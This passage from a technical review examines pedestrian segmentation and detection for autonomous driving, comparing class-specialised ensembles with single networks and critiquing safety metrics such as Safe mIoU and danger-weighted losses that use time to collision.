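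The experiment also lacks a control for the effect of averaging, which often improves results even when none of the networks specialises. The ensemble should also be compared with three all-class networks that differ only in their random initialisation. The gain from averaging can be small, however. For example, in *Vision Transformer Ensembles for Panoramic Street Segmentation*, Bıçakçı (2026) averaged three such networks on Turkish street scenes and gained only 0.18 points of mIoU over the best one at the original image size.

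Bıçakçı also used a simple check on small differences that would suit the Zenseact experiment. The software randomly draws a new set of images from the validation images, allowing repeats, and compares both systems on it. It repeats this 5,000 times, and the spread of the differences indicates how much the result depends on the particular images. The check doesn't capture differences between training runs; measuring those would require training each network several times.

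### A better single network

The strongest evidence against splitting up the classes comes from the same team's follow-up. CLFTv2 is a single network for all classes, and two versions of it beat the ensemble for people and vehicles. The table gives IoU in per cent and the computing time per frame:

| Network | Human | Vehicle | Sign | Parameters | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble (May) | 39.2 | 70.8 | 44.0 | 383 million | 94 ms |
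| CLFTv2-Base | 43.4 | 71.8 | 42.2 | 103 million | 54 ms |
| CLFTv2-Large | 44.9 | 72.6 | 43.2 | 211 million | 82 ms |

The two papers used different graphics cards, but CLFT-Hybrid takes about the same time on both (36 and 37 ms), so the times are roughly comparable. CLFTv2-Base takes little more than half the ensemble's time and has fewer parameters than a single CLFT-Hybrid, but scores 1.8 points lower on signs.

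CLFTv2 processes the image at four levels of detail, whereas the older design uses one fixed resolution. Fine detail matters for small objects. Tahves and colleagues reduced the input of CLFTv2-Base from 384 by 384 pixels to 256 by 256, so each person covered less than half as many pixels. They also shrank the area that the network compares at once. With both changes, mIoU fell from 52.5% to 45.7%.

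A larger network is not always better. CLFT-Large has 341 million parameters, nearly as many as the ensemble, but in the May results it scored 34.4% for people on fair days, while the much smaller CLFT-Hybrid scored 39.1%. The better design also depends on the data. On images from Waymo, the American robotaxi company, CLFT-Large beat CLFTv2-Large by 2.3 points for people and 12.0 for vehicles.

The September paper also reports recall and precision. For people on fair days, CLFTv2-Large has a recall of 83.5% and a precision of 51.4%, while Mask2Former-Large, a rival design, has 61.4% and 64.1%. Their overall human IoUs are close, at 44.9% and 43.3%, but on fair days, for every 1,000 real human pixels, CLFTv2-Large finds about 220 more than Mask2Former-Large and mislabels about 450 more other pixels as human. CLFTv2's training weights human pixels 200 times as heavily as background pixels,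 which may explain much of this difference. The May paper reports only IoU for its specialised networks, so it is unclear whether they find more people or raise fewer false alarms.

### Two models on the Waymo leaderboard

The system that led Waymo's panoptic segmentation leaderboard in September 2026 provides a better-controlled test of extra computing. Panoptic segmentation labels every pixel and also tells individual objects apart. In Waymo's video version, each car or pedestrian must keep the same identity over 100 frames and across five cameras. *Hard-Region Supervision* (Yang, 2026) describes the leading system, which scored 0.355 on the main measure, while the runner-up scored 0.319.

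The entry combines two networks for all 28 classes, and the second specialises in the first one's mistakes instead of in a class:

1. Yang trains the first network in the usual way.
2. The software marks the pixels that this network gets wrong, which lie mostly along the edges of objects, and widens the marked area by five pixels.
3. The second network starts as a copy of the first and trains further, with an extra loss on the marked area.
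4. On new images, the software averages the class probabilities of both networks.

On 20 validation videos, the first network alone reached an mIoU of 62.9%. Adding a second network trained without the extra loss raised this to 63.5%, while adding one trained with it raised it to 64.5%. Yang can thus separate the benefit of using two networks (0.6 points) from the benefit of specialisation (0.9 points), a comparison the May experiment lacked.

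These are the results for some of the classes, in per cent. Pedestrians and cyclists are separate classes here.

| Class | IoU | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 86.6 → 87.6 | 92.0 → 92.6 | 93.7 → 94.2 |
| Cyclist | 84.5 → 86.3 | 92.9 → 94.2 | 90.3 → 91.1 |
| Car | 93.8 → 94.8 | 97.1 → 97.3 | 96.5 → 97.4 |
| Truck | 59.7 → 71.1 | 69.6 → 81.5 | 80.7 → 84.8 |
| Bus | 44.8 → 43.8 | 55.1 → 55.8 | 70.5 → 67.0 |
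| Other large vehicles | 26.0 → 21.6 | 33.7 → 34.2 | 53.0 → 36.9 |

Pedestrian recall and precision both rose, unlike in most of the experiments with loss weights and decision rules. But the gain was small, with the share of pedestrian pixels missed falling from 6.3% to 5.8%.

IoU rose in 24 of the 28 classes and fell in two, buses and other large vehicles. Yang suspects that some of their pixels are now labelled as trucks, the class that gained most. These losses are fairly tolerable, since mistaking a bus for a truck is probably much less dangerous than missing a person. The remaining two classes stayed at zero. One is motorcyclists, whom neither version labelled correctly at all, and a rise in mIoU does not make up for that. Yang attributes the failure to the rarity of motorcyclists and to errors in the labels.

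### What extra computing can and cannot fix

More computation can remove a trade-off when the network has too little capacity or detail to learn every class well. The Waymo result for pedestrians and the improvement for signs on the Zenseact frames are consistent with this. But extra computation does little for pixels that are ambiguous in the image itself, and favouring pedestrians there still worsens results for other classes.

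Even where the IoU table shows no trade-off, there may still be one in processing time. The May ensemble takes about 58 ms longer per frame than the baseline, and a car at 50 km/h travels 0.8 metres in that time. Running the three networks in parallel on separate processors could avoid most of the delay, but would require more hardware and power. The ensemble should therefore be compared with the best single network that runs in the same time, and on the Zenseact frames CLFTv2 does better for people in that comparison.

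Distillation could avoid the extra computation in the car. Engineers train one network, the student, to imitate a slower teacher, then install only the student. Tahves and colleagues suggest this for their ensemble but did not try it. Yang writes that two networks are impractical for self-driving and also proposes distillation. For networks that specialise in hard regions, however, Yang says it "remains to be verified".

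Related experiments suggest that distilling the separate models into one could work. *Learning From Multiple Experts* (Xiang, Ding and Han, 2020) trained image classifiers on more balanced subsets of classes and distilled them into one student. *DUDES* (2023) distilled an ensemble into one student on Cityscapes, but to reproduce the ensemble's uncertainty, not to help particular classes. *KDTwin* (2026) used distillation to improve small driving networks without slowing them down, but only for lanes and drivable areas.

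The closest test of class-specialised teachers used laser-like 3D scans of rooms. Wu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous and Adept Snapshot Distillation for 3D Semantic Segmentation*, trained one network and saved the version that did best on each class. Each saved version then taught the student only about points whose true label was its class. This avoids conflicts between teachers, and it is possible because the true labels are available during training. The combined teachers reached an mIoU of 79.0%, the student 78.0% and the same network without distillation 77.5%. The student ran as fast as the ordinary network but kept only a third of the teachers' advantage over it. If distilling the Zenseact ensemble kept the same share, its estimated all-weather gain for people would shrink from 0.7 points to about 0.2.

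## Scoring dangerous mistakes: Safe mIoU on the IDD-AW dataset

The Zenseact and Waymo experiments evaluated networks mainly by IoU, which depends on how many pixels are wrong but not on how dangerous the mistakes are. *IDD-AW* (Shaik, Malreddy and colleagues, 2023) proposed a stricter score, Safe mIoU, and tested it on Indian street scenes in bad weather. Safe mIoU reveals failures that mIoU does not show, especially missed people in the rain. But its penalties depend on how similar two classes are, which is only a rough guide to harm, and it can give a higher score to a network that mistakes people for road than to one that mistakes them for riders.

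### Why mIoU misses the danger

mIoU counts each mislabelled pixel as a miss for the correct class and a false positive for the predicted class. It therefore treats labelling a pedestrian pixel as road the same as labelling a bus pixel as truck, although the first mistake could kill someone and the second hardly matters.

If anything, mIoU penalises the dangerous mistake less. Road covers so many pixels that wrongly labelling a few more as road barely lowers its IoU. Wrongly labelling the same number as truck lowers the truck IoU more, because trucks are rarer.

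### How Safe mIoU works

Safe mIoU bases its penalties on a tree of classes. *IDD* (Varma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2019) introduced the tree for an earlier collection of about 10,000 Indian street scenes. Its four levels have 7, 16, 26 and 30 labels. The seven groups at the top are drivable surfaces, non-drivable surfaces, living things, vehicles, roadside objects, far objects and sky.

The distance between two classes is half the number of steps between them in the tree. Truck and bus share a parent, so their distance is 1. Person and road belong to different top-level groups, so their distance is 3.

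Shaik and colleagues give the distance between the person and rider classes as 1 in the text but 2 in a diagram. *Supplementary Material for IDD-AW* (2024) supports a distance of 2, because both classes are living things but have different immediate parents.

The developer also chooses a set of important classes. The score for class c is then

Safe IoU(c) = IoU(c) − Σₛ [d(c, s)/n] × M(c, s)/U(c)

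Here M(c, s) is the number of pixels of class c that have the wrong label s, d(c, s) is the tree distance and n is the number of levels. U(c) is the denominator of the ordinary IoU, TP + FP + FN. The sum has two cases:

- If c is important, it covers every wrong label.
- If c is not important, it covers only wrong labels that are important classes.

The important set includes people but not buildings or sky, so labelling a person as sky or a building as a person brings a penalty, but labelling a building as sky does not. Safe mIoU is the unweighted average of these scores over all classes, and it can be negative.

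The value of n has to be inferred, and it is almost certainly 3. The tree has four levels, but the supplement reports scores for the 26 classes at the third level. One published class score is −99%, and with n = 4 the lowest possible score would be −75%. With n = 3, a missed pixel has a weight w of 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

The default set of important classes is also ambiguous. Shaik and colleagues define it as traffic participants (living things and vehicles) plus roadside objects, but then describe it as everything except far objects and sky, which would add the road and other surfaces. The results fit the broader definition better, because sidewalk falls from an IoU of 48% to a Safe IoU of 16%, and the narrower definition would not penalise mistaking sidewalk for road.

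### Two networks with the same pedestrian IoU

Suppose an image has 900 person pixels. Two networks each find 600 of them, miss 300 and wrongly label 100 building pixels as person. Both have a person IoU of 600/1,000, or 60%. The first network labels the missed pixels as rider and the second labels them as road. For an important class, the formula simplifies to

Safe IoU = (TP − weighted misses) / (TP + FP + FN)

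The first network scores (600 − 200)/1,000 = 40% for people, or 50% if the distance between person and rider is 1. The second scores (600 − 300)/1,000 = 30%. Safe IoU therefore ranks the networks correctly for this class.

The order can change once the average includes the other classes. Suppose the image also has 1,000 rider pixels and 100,000 road pixels, and both networks label all of them correctly.

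| Score | People labelled as rider | People labelled as road |
|---|---|---|
| Person IoU | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Person Safe IoU | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Rider Safe IoU | 76.9% | 100.0% |
| Road Safe IoU | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| Mean of the three Safe IoUs | 72.3% | 76.6% |

The network that labels people as road scores higher. Its 300 false road pixels barely lower the IoU of a very large class, while the other network's 300 false rider pixels greatly lower the IoU of a small one. With 10,000 rider pixels instead of 1,000, the order would reverse, even though the mistakes about people would be the same. Safe mIoU penalises the dangerous mistake more than mIoU does, but not always enough to give the network that makes it the lower score.

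### Missed people in the rain

IDD-AW contains 5,000 pairs of colour and near-infrared images: 1,500 in rain, 1,500 in fog, 1,000 in low light and 1,000 in snow. Shaik and colleagues chose them from 202 drives through Indian cities, countryside and hills. They kept each drive entirely in either the training set or the test set, so that a network isn't tested on streets it was trained on.

They trained InternImage-b, a strong general-purpose network, on the colour images. It reached an mIoU of 64%. Its Safe mIoU was 60% with only traffic participants as important classes and 51% with the default set. In snow, mIoU was 53% and Safe mIoU 28%. These are its scores for people:

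| Condition | Person IoU | Person Safe IoU |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76% | 64% |
| Rain | 48% | 15% |
| Fog | 62% | 41% |
| Low light | 73% | 60% |
| Snow | 80% | 70% |

An IoU of 48% could come from many misses or many false alarms, but the Safe IoU shows that misses were the main problem in rain. For every 100 pixels in the IoU's denominator, 48 were correct and the penalty was 33. A missed pixel adds at most 1 to the penalty, so at least 33 of the 100 were misses and at most 19 were false alarms. The network therefore missed at least about 40% of the person pixels.

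That result probably depends on a small number of scenes. The overall IoU averages the scores for each condition, weighted by the number of pixels that are people or are labelled as people. For the overall score to be 76% when the score in rain is 48%, the rainy images can hold no more than about 15% of those pixels, although they make up 29% of the test images. The test set also comes from only about 40 drives, so a few difficult streets could account for much of the drop.

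A smaller version of the network, InternImage-s, had nearly the same mIoU (63.4%) but a Safe mIoU of 47.3%. Safe mIoU can therefore distinguish between networks with almost equal mIoU.

### Does it reward seeing pedestrians everywhere?

Safe IoU tolerates more false alarms than ordinary IoU. Finding a missed pixel adds 1 to the correct pixels and also removes a penalty of w. The score for people therefore rises whenever

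(1 + w) × new true positives / new false positives > current Safe IoU

For people in the rain, ordinary IoU would rise as long as each newly found pixel brought no more than about 2 false ones. Safe IoU would rise with up to 13 false pixels for each one found, if the model had labelled the missed pixels as road.

This difference can reverse the result of an experiment. When Xiang and colleagues tested the importance-aware loss on CamVid with their weaker network, pedestrian recall improved, but false alarms lowered pedestrian IoU by about 4 points. Safe IoU would have risen from 16.2% to 18.5% if every missed pixel had the maximum weight.

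But the tolerance is limited, since the altruistic cost matrix of 2019 would have lowered Safe IoU for people in the street region from 81% to 41%, even with the maximum weight.

False alarms also lower the score of the class whose pixels were mislabelled, but a few hundred road pixels labelled as people barely change the score for road. The measure therefore penalises missing people more than falsely detecting them, mainly because people fill few pixels and not because anyone has judged how much harm either mistake does.

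Another flaw in the formula is that false alarms raise a class's score when it is negative. If a network finds 300 of 1,000 bicycle pixels and labels the other 700 as road, the class scores (300 − 700)/1,000 = −40%. Adding 1,000 false bicycle pixels doubles the denominator and raises the score to −20%. Bicycles have an overall Safe IoU of −22% on IDD-AW, so a developer could improve that score by adding false alarms.

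### Does tree distance track harm?

Varma and colleagues built the tree to handle labels that are hard to tell apart, merging the most ambiguous ones at each level. This grouping makes sense for annotation but has little to do with collisions.

Some distances match common sense, such as the short one between bus and truck, but others do not. A person labelled as a car gets the same maximum penalty as a person labelled as road, although an autonomous vehicle might well brake in the first case and hit the person in the second. Labelling sidewalk as kerb also gets the maximum penalty, because kerbs count as roadside objects. Yet mistaking an unsafe muddy verge for road gets a smaller penalty, because both count as drivable surfaces.

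The distances are also symmetrical. Labelling a person as road and labelling road as a person both have a distance of 3, whereas respondents to the 2022 public survey rated the first mistake 10 to 30 times as serious. A confusion cost matrix could fix this by replacing the tree distances in the formula, but someone would have to choose its values.

### Ranking networks by Safe mIoU

Averaging over all classes can still hide a poor result for pedestrians. If the person score fell from 64% to 15% and nothing else changed, the average over 26 classes would fall by only 1.9 points. The score of −99% for bicycles in snow has twice that effect, even if the test images contain very few bicycles.

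A competition on IDD-AW shows the same problem. Shaik, Nagar and colleagues (2024), in *ICPR 2024 Competition on Safe Segmentation of Drive Scenes in Unstructured Traffic*, ranked six teams and two of the organisers' own baselines by Safe mIoU. These are the results for the top three teams and the baselines:

| Entry | mIoU | Safe mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| KweenCoders (first) | 68.3% | 55.1% |
| SixthSenseSegmentation (second) | 68.5% | 52.1% |
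| SemSeggers (third) | 67.6% | 51.6% |
| Baseline, colour and near-infrared | 67.3% | 51.5% |
| Baseline, colour only | 64.7% | 51.3% |

The competition report lists these Safe mIoU scores under traffic participants only, and higher scores (64.7% for the winner) under the default set. The headings must be swapped, because the default set adds important classes, which can only add penalties. The 51.3% also matches the default score from 2023. The winner is the same either way. The competition page of IIIT Hyderabad, the institute behind the dataset, lists an entry with the same mIoU as the second-placed team but a Safe mIoU of 54.5%, which matches neither column.

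The team with the best mIoU came second when ranked by Safe mIoU. Near-infrared images raised the baseline's mIoU by 2.6 points but its Safe mIoU by only 0.2.

But the ranking does not reliably show which models detect pedestrians best. SemSeggers finished behind SixthSenseSegmentation despite having a higher Safe IoU for people, 72% against 67%. Its scores for other classes were lower, including 44% against 72% for trucks.

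The competition provides little evidence about training for safety. KweenCoders wrote that they had refined their loss for Safe mIoU, but the loss they describe is half cross-entropy and half Dice loss, a standard measure of overlap. Neither half uses tree distances or singles out important classes. SemSeggers state that they did not train on Safe mIoU. In 2023, Shaik and colleagues left finding a suitable loss to future work.

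### Where the wrong pixels lie

Two hundred wrong pixels scattered along the outlines of buildings are harmless, while 200 in one clump in front of the car could be a child. Safe mIoU gives the same penalty wherever the pixels are. Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, proposed a check based on position and clustering:

1. Ignore errors outside a critical region. In their test this is a block at the bottom centre of the image, with 70% of its height and 60% of its width.
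2. Ignore errors on the border between two objects if the network chose the class on the other side of the border.
3. Slide square windows of at least 20 by 20 pixels over the remaining errors. If at least half the pixels in any window are wrong, the image is unsafe.

The minimum window size should match the smallest object that matters at a given distance. With Cheng and colleagues' example camera, one pixel covers about 0.9 cm at 50 metres, so a 20-pixel window covers about 19 cm.

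Two Cityscapes images illustrate the idea. The network labels 86% of the pixels correctly in one and 84% in the other, but the check rates the first unsafe and the second safe. Two chosen images are not enough to show how often the check would be right.

The metric's settings can also cause it to overlook a pedestrian. A missed person 9 pixels wide fills at most 45% of a 20-by-20-pixel window, so the image passes as safe. Cheng and colleagues suggest tall, narrow windows for such cases. Someone about to step into the road from the edge of the picture may also be entirely outside the critical region.

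The check treats all wrong labels alike, so a clump of road labelled as sidewalk counts as much as a missed person. Cheng and colleagues allow for weighting particular confusions. Applying the check only to people labelled as drivable surface would combine the useful parts of both methods.

### The worst images

A third approach scores a network on the images where it does worst. For each class, Wang and colleagues compute the IoU in every image that contains the class, sort the results and average the lowest 1% or 5%. For applications where the worst cases matter most, they recommend a broader score, which averages the results for the lowest 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. This gives extra weight to low-scoring images without depending on only a few.

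Scoring each image separately can considerably change how two models compare. On Cityscapes, DeepLabV3+ beats U-Net on trucks by 84.9% to 65.6% when pixels are pooled across all images, but by only 55.3% to 53.0% when each image counts equally. U-Net does badly on large trucks close to the camera, which dominate the pooled score.

Training can improve the scores for individual images without changing mIoU. On Cityscapes, a loss designed for this purpose raised the average over images and classes from 67.6% to 70.5%, while ordinary mIoU stayed at about 80.7%.

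The method has a serious gap for pedestrians because it skips images that do not contain the class. A network can therefore label parts of an empty street as pedestrians without lowering its pedestrian score. When there are only two classes, Wang and colleagues instead give a score of zero to any image that lacks the class but has a false detection. This closes the gap, but it penalises a single wrong pixel as heavily as a falsely detected crowd.

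Looking only at the worst class doesn't solve the problem either. On IDD-AW, that class is bicycles, with an IoU of 5%, so the poor result for people in the rain would go unnoticed.

### What newer benchmarks report

Safe mIoU does not seem to have become a standard score. *SydneyScapes* (2025), a collection of Australian street scenes, uses plain mIoU over 19 classes, and *AD-SAM* uses mIoU as its main score on Cityscapes and BDD100K. *RAHF-Net* also uses mIoU as its main score, but adds separate IoUs for road, building, traffic sign and pedestrian to show whether a method helps small, safety-relevant objects or only the large background classes. Adding these scores is an improvement that takes little extra work, though IoU alone still doesn't separate missed pedestrians from false detections.

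Work on safety scores has continued for other tasks. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) combines the risks from errors in object detection and lane detection into one score.

*Safety-oriented sidewalk and road segmentation for smartphone-based assistive navigation* (2026) measures dangerous mistakes more directly, in software that guides people along pavements. It reports how often the network labels road as sidewalk, which could lead a user into traffic. It gives the rate of the opposite mistake separately, along with the full confusion matrix and the failures in individual images. Readers can understand these figures without knowing about class trees. For a car, the equivalent would be the share of pedestrian pixels that the network labels as road.

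### Figures to ask for beside mIoU

- Pedestrian recall and precision, with a statement of whether the class includes riders. IoU alone can't show which of the two is poor.
- The labels that missed pedestrian pixels received, especially the share labelled as road or another drivable surface.
- The number of people missed entirely and the number of false people, including those in images where nobody is present.
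- The same figures for rain, fog, darkness and snow, with the number of people and separate drives behind each one.
- The pedestrian score on the worst 5% of the images that contain people, together with the images themselves, since some low scores come from faulty labels.
- The spread over several training runs.
- For any Safe mIoU, the important classes, the distances, the value of n and the separate score for pedestrians.

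## Weighting pedestrians by danger as well as by class

Safe mIoU, cost matrices and class weights all rank mistakes by class. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 km/h with a stopped truck 15 metres ahead in its lane and a pedestrian 60 metres away behind a fence. A fixed ranking with pedestrians at the top counts missing the pedestrian as the worse mistake, but the car will hit the truck in 1.8 seconds unless it brakes.

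Researchers have tried to fix this by weighting each object or pixel by how soon the car could hit it, or by whether it would change what the car does. In a training experiment led by Maria Lyssenko at Bosch, two detectors missed 21% and 38% fewer of the pedestrians in most danger, and overall accuracy barely changed, but those reductions amounted to only four and five people. Estimates of danger can also be badly wrong, especially for pedestrians.

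### Distance and time to collision

Distance is the simplest measure of danger. In 2021, Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, in *From Evaluation to Verification*, tested how it affects segmentation. They trained DeepLabv3+ on images from CARLA, a driving simulator that records how far away everything is, and tested it on 486 images with 1,196 pedestrians. IoU for individual pedestrians fell roughly in a straight line as distance grew. They then defined a score in metres:

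dIoU(δ) = the largest distance d such that every pedestrian within d has an IoU of at least δ

The network reached 54 metres for δ = 0.15 and 33 metres for δ = 0.5. The public survey assumed a braking distance of 46.5 metres at 50 km/h, so at that speed the network would meet the looser standard but not the stricter one.

This score depends on the worst case, so it reflects even one badly segmented pedestrian close to the car, which an average can hide. Adding test images can therefore lower the score but never raise it, which makes scores from test sets of different sizes hard to compare. The test was also fairly easy, because all the images showed the same simulated town in daylight and constant weather, and Lyssenko and colleagues left out those with more than seven pedestrians.

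Unlike distance, time to collision accounts for speed. In its simplest form, it is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For the stopped truck, this gives 15 / 8.3 = 1.8 seconds. If the truck were also moving at 30 km/h, the gap would not be closing and the time to collision would be infinite, even with the truck three metres ahead.

Pedestrians are harder to predict because they can turn or speed up at any moment. Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safety-Aware Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Systems*, therefore used a worst-case version. The software computes every position that the car could reach by time t and every position that the pedestrian could reach, and finds the earliest time at which the two sets overlap:

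TTC = min { t : R_car(t) ∩ R_pedestrian(t) ≠ ∅ }

Someone walking alongside the road thus gets a finite time to collision, because they might step off the kerb.

This study used detectors that draw a box around each person instead of labelling pixels. On recorded drives from the Argoverse dataset, the method found potentially dangerous encounters in which the detector failed, even when tracking software processed its output. Two networks with similar overall performance differed significantly in how many critical situations the method found.

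### The safety-adapted loss

The next step was to use danger in training. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, gave every pedestrian in the training images a danger score κ between 0 and 1. It combines a score for distance d with a score for worst-case time to collision:

κ_d = 1 − (d / d_max)²

κ_c = 1 − (TTC / TTC_max)²

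κ = (2κ_c + κ_d) / 3

The scores are zero beyond the limits d_max and TTC_max. Each score stays high for everyone near the car and falls quickly towards the limit. The shape of this curve was inspired by *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022), which proposed weighting detection errors by their effect on driving.

With limits of 60 metres and 6 seconds, for example, a pedestrian 15 metres away whom the car could hit in 1.8 seconds would score 0.92. One 60 metres away and more than 6 seconds from any possible collision would score 0.

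Time to collision counts twice as much as distance because it reflects movement. Distance is included because time to collision can miss pedestrians who are close to a slow car. The car can't travel far in a few seconds, so even a pedestrian right beside it can have a long time to collision.

The danger score then lowers the exponent in focal loss, which Wang and Pan had varied by class:

loss = −α (1 − p)^(2 − κ) log p

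Here p is the probability that the network assigns to a real pedestrian, and α is a constant. The danger score multiplies the ordinary loss, whose exponent is 2, by (1 − p)^(−κ). For a pedestrian with κ = 1, this factor is 10 when p = 0.9, 2 when p = 0.5 and only 1.1 when p = 0.1. Most of the extra emphasis goes to people the network already detects. The score can strengthen an uncertain detection, but it does little for a complete miss, which already gets almost full weight in the ordinary loss.

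This loss would not solve the problem of the stopped truck either, because Lyssenko and colleagues set κ to zero for every class except pedestrians. The loss weights some pedestrians more heavily than others but gives no extra weight to a vehicle in the car's path.

### What happened to nearby pedestrians

Lyssenko and colleagues trained two box detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, on front-camera images from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes. They sorted the pedestrians in the validation images into three zones:

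- **Critical:** within 20 metres and less than 1.7 seconds from a possible collision (159 pedestrians). A car at 30 mph needs about 1.7 seconds to brake.
- **Potentially critical:** within 20 metres but with more time (1,126).
- **Non-critical:** everyone else (about 6,400).

The table gives results in per cent for ordinary focal loss and the safety-adapted loss. Average precision summarises how well a detector balances missed people against false alarms.

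| Score | RetinaNet | FCOS |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, critical | 88.1 → 90.6 | 91.8 → 95.0 |
| Recall, potentially critical | 79.0 → 80.3 | 87.9 → 87.8 |
| Recall, non-critical | 44.1 → 43.3 | 64.9 → 64.4 |
| Precision, all zones | 78.2 → 77.8 | 31.6 → 32.2 |
| Average precision, all zones | 44.1 → 44.0 | 47.6 → 47.4 |

RetinaNet missed 15 critical pedestrians instead of 19, and FCOS missed 8 instead of 13. These results are encouraging, but another training run could easily change each count by a few pedestrians.

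A simpler change did nearly as well with RetinaNet. Lowering the exponent from 2 to 1 for every object, regardless of danger, left 16 critical pedestrians undetected, one more than with the safety-adapted loss. With FCOS the same change left 27 undetected, so the danger score made a much bigger difference with that detector.

Time to collision added less than one might expect from its double weight. When the score used distance alone, both detectors found as many critical pedestrians as with the combined score, but overall precision was lower, at 72.1% instead of 77.8% for RetinaNet and 29.1% instead of 32.2% for FCOS.

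Lyssenko and colleagues report a loss of less than one point in overall performance. That is true of the averages in the table, but FCOS lost 2.1 points of average precision for the largest boxes, which mostly show people close to the camera, and gained 4.7 points for medium-sized ones. The results for non-critical pedestrians are uncertain because two tables in the paper give different recalls for the same RetinaNet model, 43.3% and 49.2%.

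The effect on false alarms near the car is also unknown. The researchers could not sort false alarms into zones because a falsely detected pedestrian has no recorded position or speed. Critical pedestrians make up only 2% of the total, so a detector could report many more nonexistent people directly ahead without much effect on overall precision. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) proposes danger-weighted versions of both recall and precision, which would help if the detector also estimates each object's position.

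### Weighting individual pixels

Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues, in *What Does Really Count?*, a 2023 paper that includes Lyssenko among its authors, applied a similar idea to segmentation. They changed the scoring and left the training alone. Their weighted IoU for a class is

IoU_w = TP / (TP + Σ w(i))

The sum runs over every pixel i that the network missed or wrongly assigned to the class. If every weight w(i) is 1, the formula gives the ordinary IoU. The weight combines five criteria: how many people are nearby in the image, how uncertain the network's prediction is, how unusual the predicted class is at that position, how close the object is, and how severe the injuries or damage from the confusion might be.

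The paper calls the closeness criterion "time to collision", but it assumes a constant speed of 50 km/h, so the criterion measures distance. Its value falls from 2 at the camera to 0 at about 60 metres. In the opening example, errors on the truck would get about 1.5 and errors on the pedestrian 0, so this criterion alone ranks them correctly.

Some of the other criteria can give pedestrians too little weight. Errors get less weight when the network is confident, yet labelling a person as road is more dangerous when done with high confidence. The position criterion also lowers the weight if the person is standing where road usually appears. The crowding criterion gives less weight to someone alone on an empty street than to someone in a group.

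On the Cityscapes validation images, the weighted mIoU was almost the same as the ordinary one, 80.35% against 80.23%. On a small set of difficult images it was lower, 72.33% against 74.12%. Breitenstein and colleagues also replaced part of a person with road labels in one image, which then had an mIoU of 60.67% and a weighted mIoU of 56.03%. They present this gap as evidence that the weighted mIoU reflects the danger. But they do not give the image's weighted mIoU before the change, so some or all of the gap could come from other errors in the image.

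A simpler method is to weight pedestrians by where they are standing. Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning*, did this for a simulated emergency-braking system. It turns a segmentation map into a compact description of the scene, in which each object has a weight:

| Object | Weight |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the road or a crosswalk | 1.0 |
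| Truck | 0.75 |
| Pedestrian on the sidewalk | 0.5 |
| Other vehicle | 0.5 |

Trucks get more weight than cars because they can hide people. The truck in the opening example would therefore get more weight than the pedestrian if the fence ran along a sidewalk. This would be true even if the truck were 100 metres away, because the weights don't depend on distance. The weights affect only what the braking software learns from the map, so they can't correct the error if the segmentation network has labelled a person as road.

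### Would the mistake change what the car does?

A mistake matters if it leads the car to do the wrong thing, and distance and time to collision measure this only indirectly. A more direct test is to run the planning software on both the detected objects and the true ones, and compare the results. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) introduces a score based on this principle. The score gave less weight to some detections because of their distance and speed, although no rule required this. When it disagreed with standard scores about a scene, people sided with it 79% of the time.

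Such a score depends on the planner as well as the detector. Lyssenko and colleagues (2021) objected that it can evaluate only a whole driving system, so it is less useful for testing one component.

Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, used the planner while the car is driving, to decide which parts of the image deserve a closer look. Their method again works with boxes:

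1. A detector processes a small, low-resolution copy of the image, and the planner chooses an action.
2. The software inserts a hypothetical object at many positions on the road and marks those where it would change the action.
3. The detector processes the marked areas at higher resolution, along with the detected objects that the current action depends on.
4. The planner chooses again. The process repeats until there are no new areas to check.

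The main planner in the experiments looks for objects in the car's path and works out the deceleration needed to stop before each one. It slows down if any object requires at least 1 m/s² and brakes hard from 3.5 m/s². At 30 km/h, stopping within 15 metres requires

v² / 2d = 8.3² / 30 = 2.3 m/s²

The planner therefore slows the car for the truck. Ignoring reaction time, another stationary object would change that decision only if it were in the lane within about 10 metres, where the car would need to brake hard. Without the truck, the area to check would extend to about 35 metres. The pedestrian behind the fence is outside the area in both cases.

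Pham Cong and colleagues proved that, for certain planners, the method always leads to the same action as processing the whole image at high resolution. The proof assumes that the detector finds the same objects in a cropped area as in the full image, and that the cropped areas cover every position that matters. Real images meet these conditions only approximately. On three driving datasets, the action matched in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, and the detector processed 22% to 27% as many pixels.

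The results for pedestrians are weaker. Of the pedestrians and cyclists who required braking but were missing from the low-resolution detections, the method found 24% to 45%, depending on the dataset, so it still missed more than half. Shrinking the whole image to a moderate size did worse, finding 0% to 21% even though it used more pixels.

Matching the high-resolution system is also a limited goal, because that system braked, on average, in only 68% of the episodes that required braking. The new method braked in 65% of them, but it braked unnecessarily less often. In 465 simulated drives, the new method had about two preventable collisions and the high-resolution system had about five, which is too few to show which is safer.

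The planner can also miss a danger entirely, because it considers only objects within 1.2 metres either side of the centre of the car's path. A child at the kerb who is about to run out requires no braking under that rule, so nothing prompts the software to examine that area more closely.

### Differences between pedestrians

A danger score treats two people at the same distance and speed alike, even if one is much harder for the network to detect. For example, FCOS missed partly hidden people more often than people in full view, although the safety-adapted loss improved recall for critical pedestrians at all four nuScenes visibility levels.

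Children are harder to detect at a distance because they are smaller. A 1.1-metre child covers about 40% as many pixels as a 1.75-metre adult at the same distance, and has to be 12.6 metres away to appear as tall as the adult does at 20 metres. If a network can only detect people who appear at least that tall, a car travelling at 50 km/h gets about half a second less warning of the child than of the adult.

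The scores described here do not depend on age or skin colour. A network could therefore have good danger-weighted recall overall but still miss children or darker-skinned people more often than others at the same distance. Checking for this requires test images labelled by group and a separate recall for each group. The comparison should also account for distance, lighting and visibility, since a group that appears farther away in the test images will seem harder to detect.

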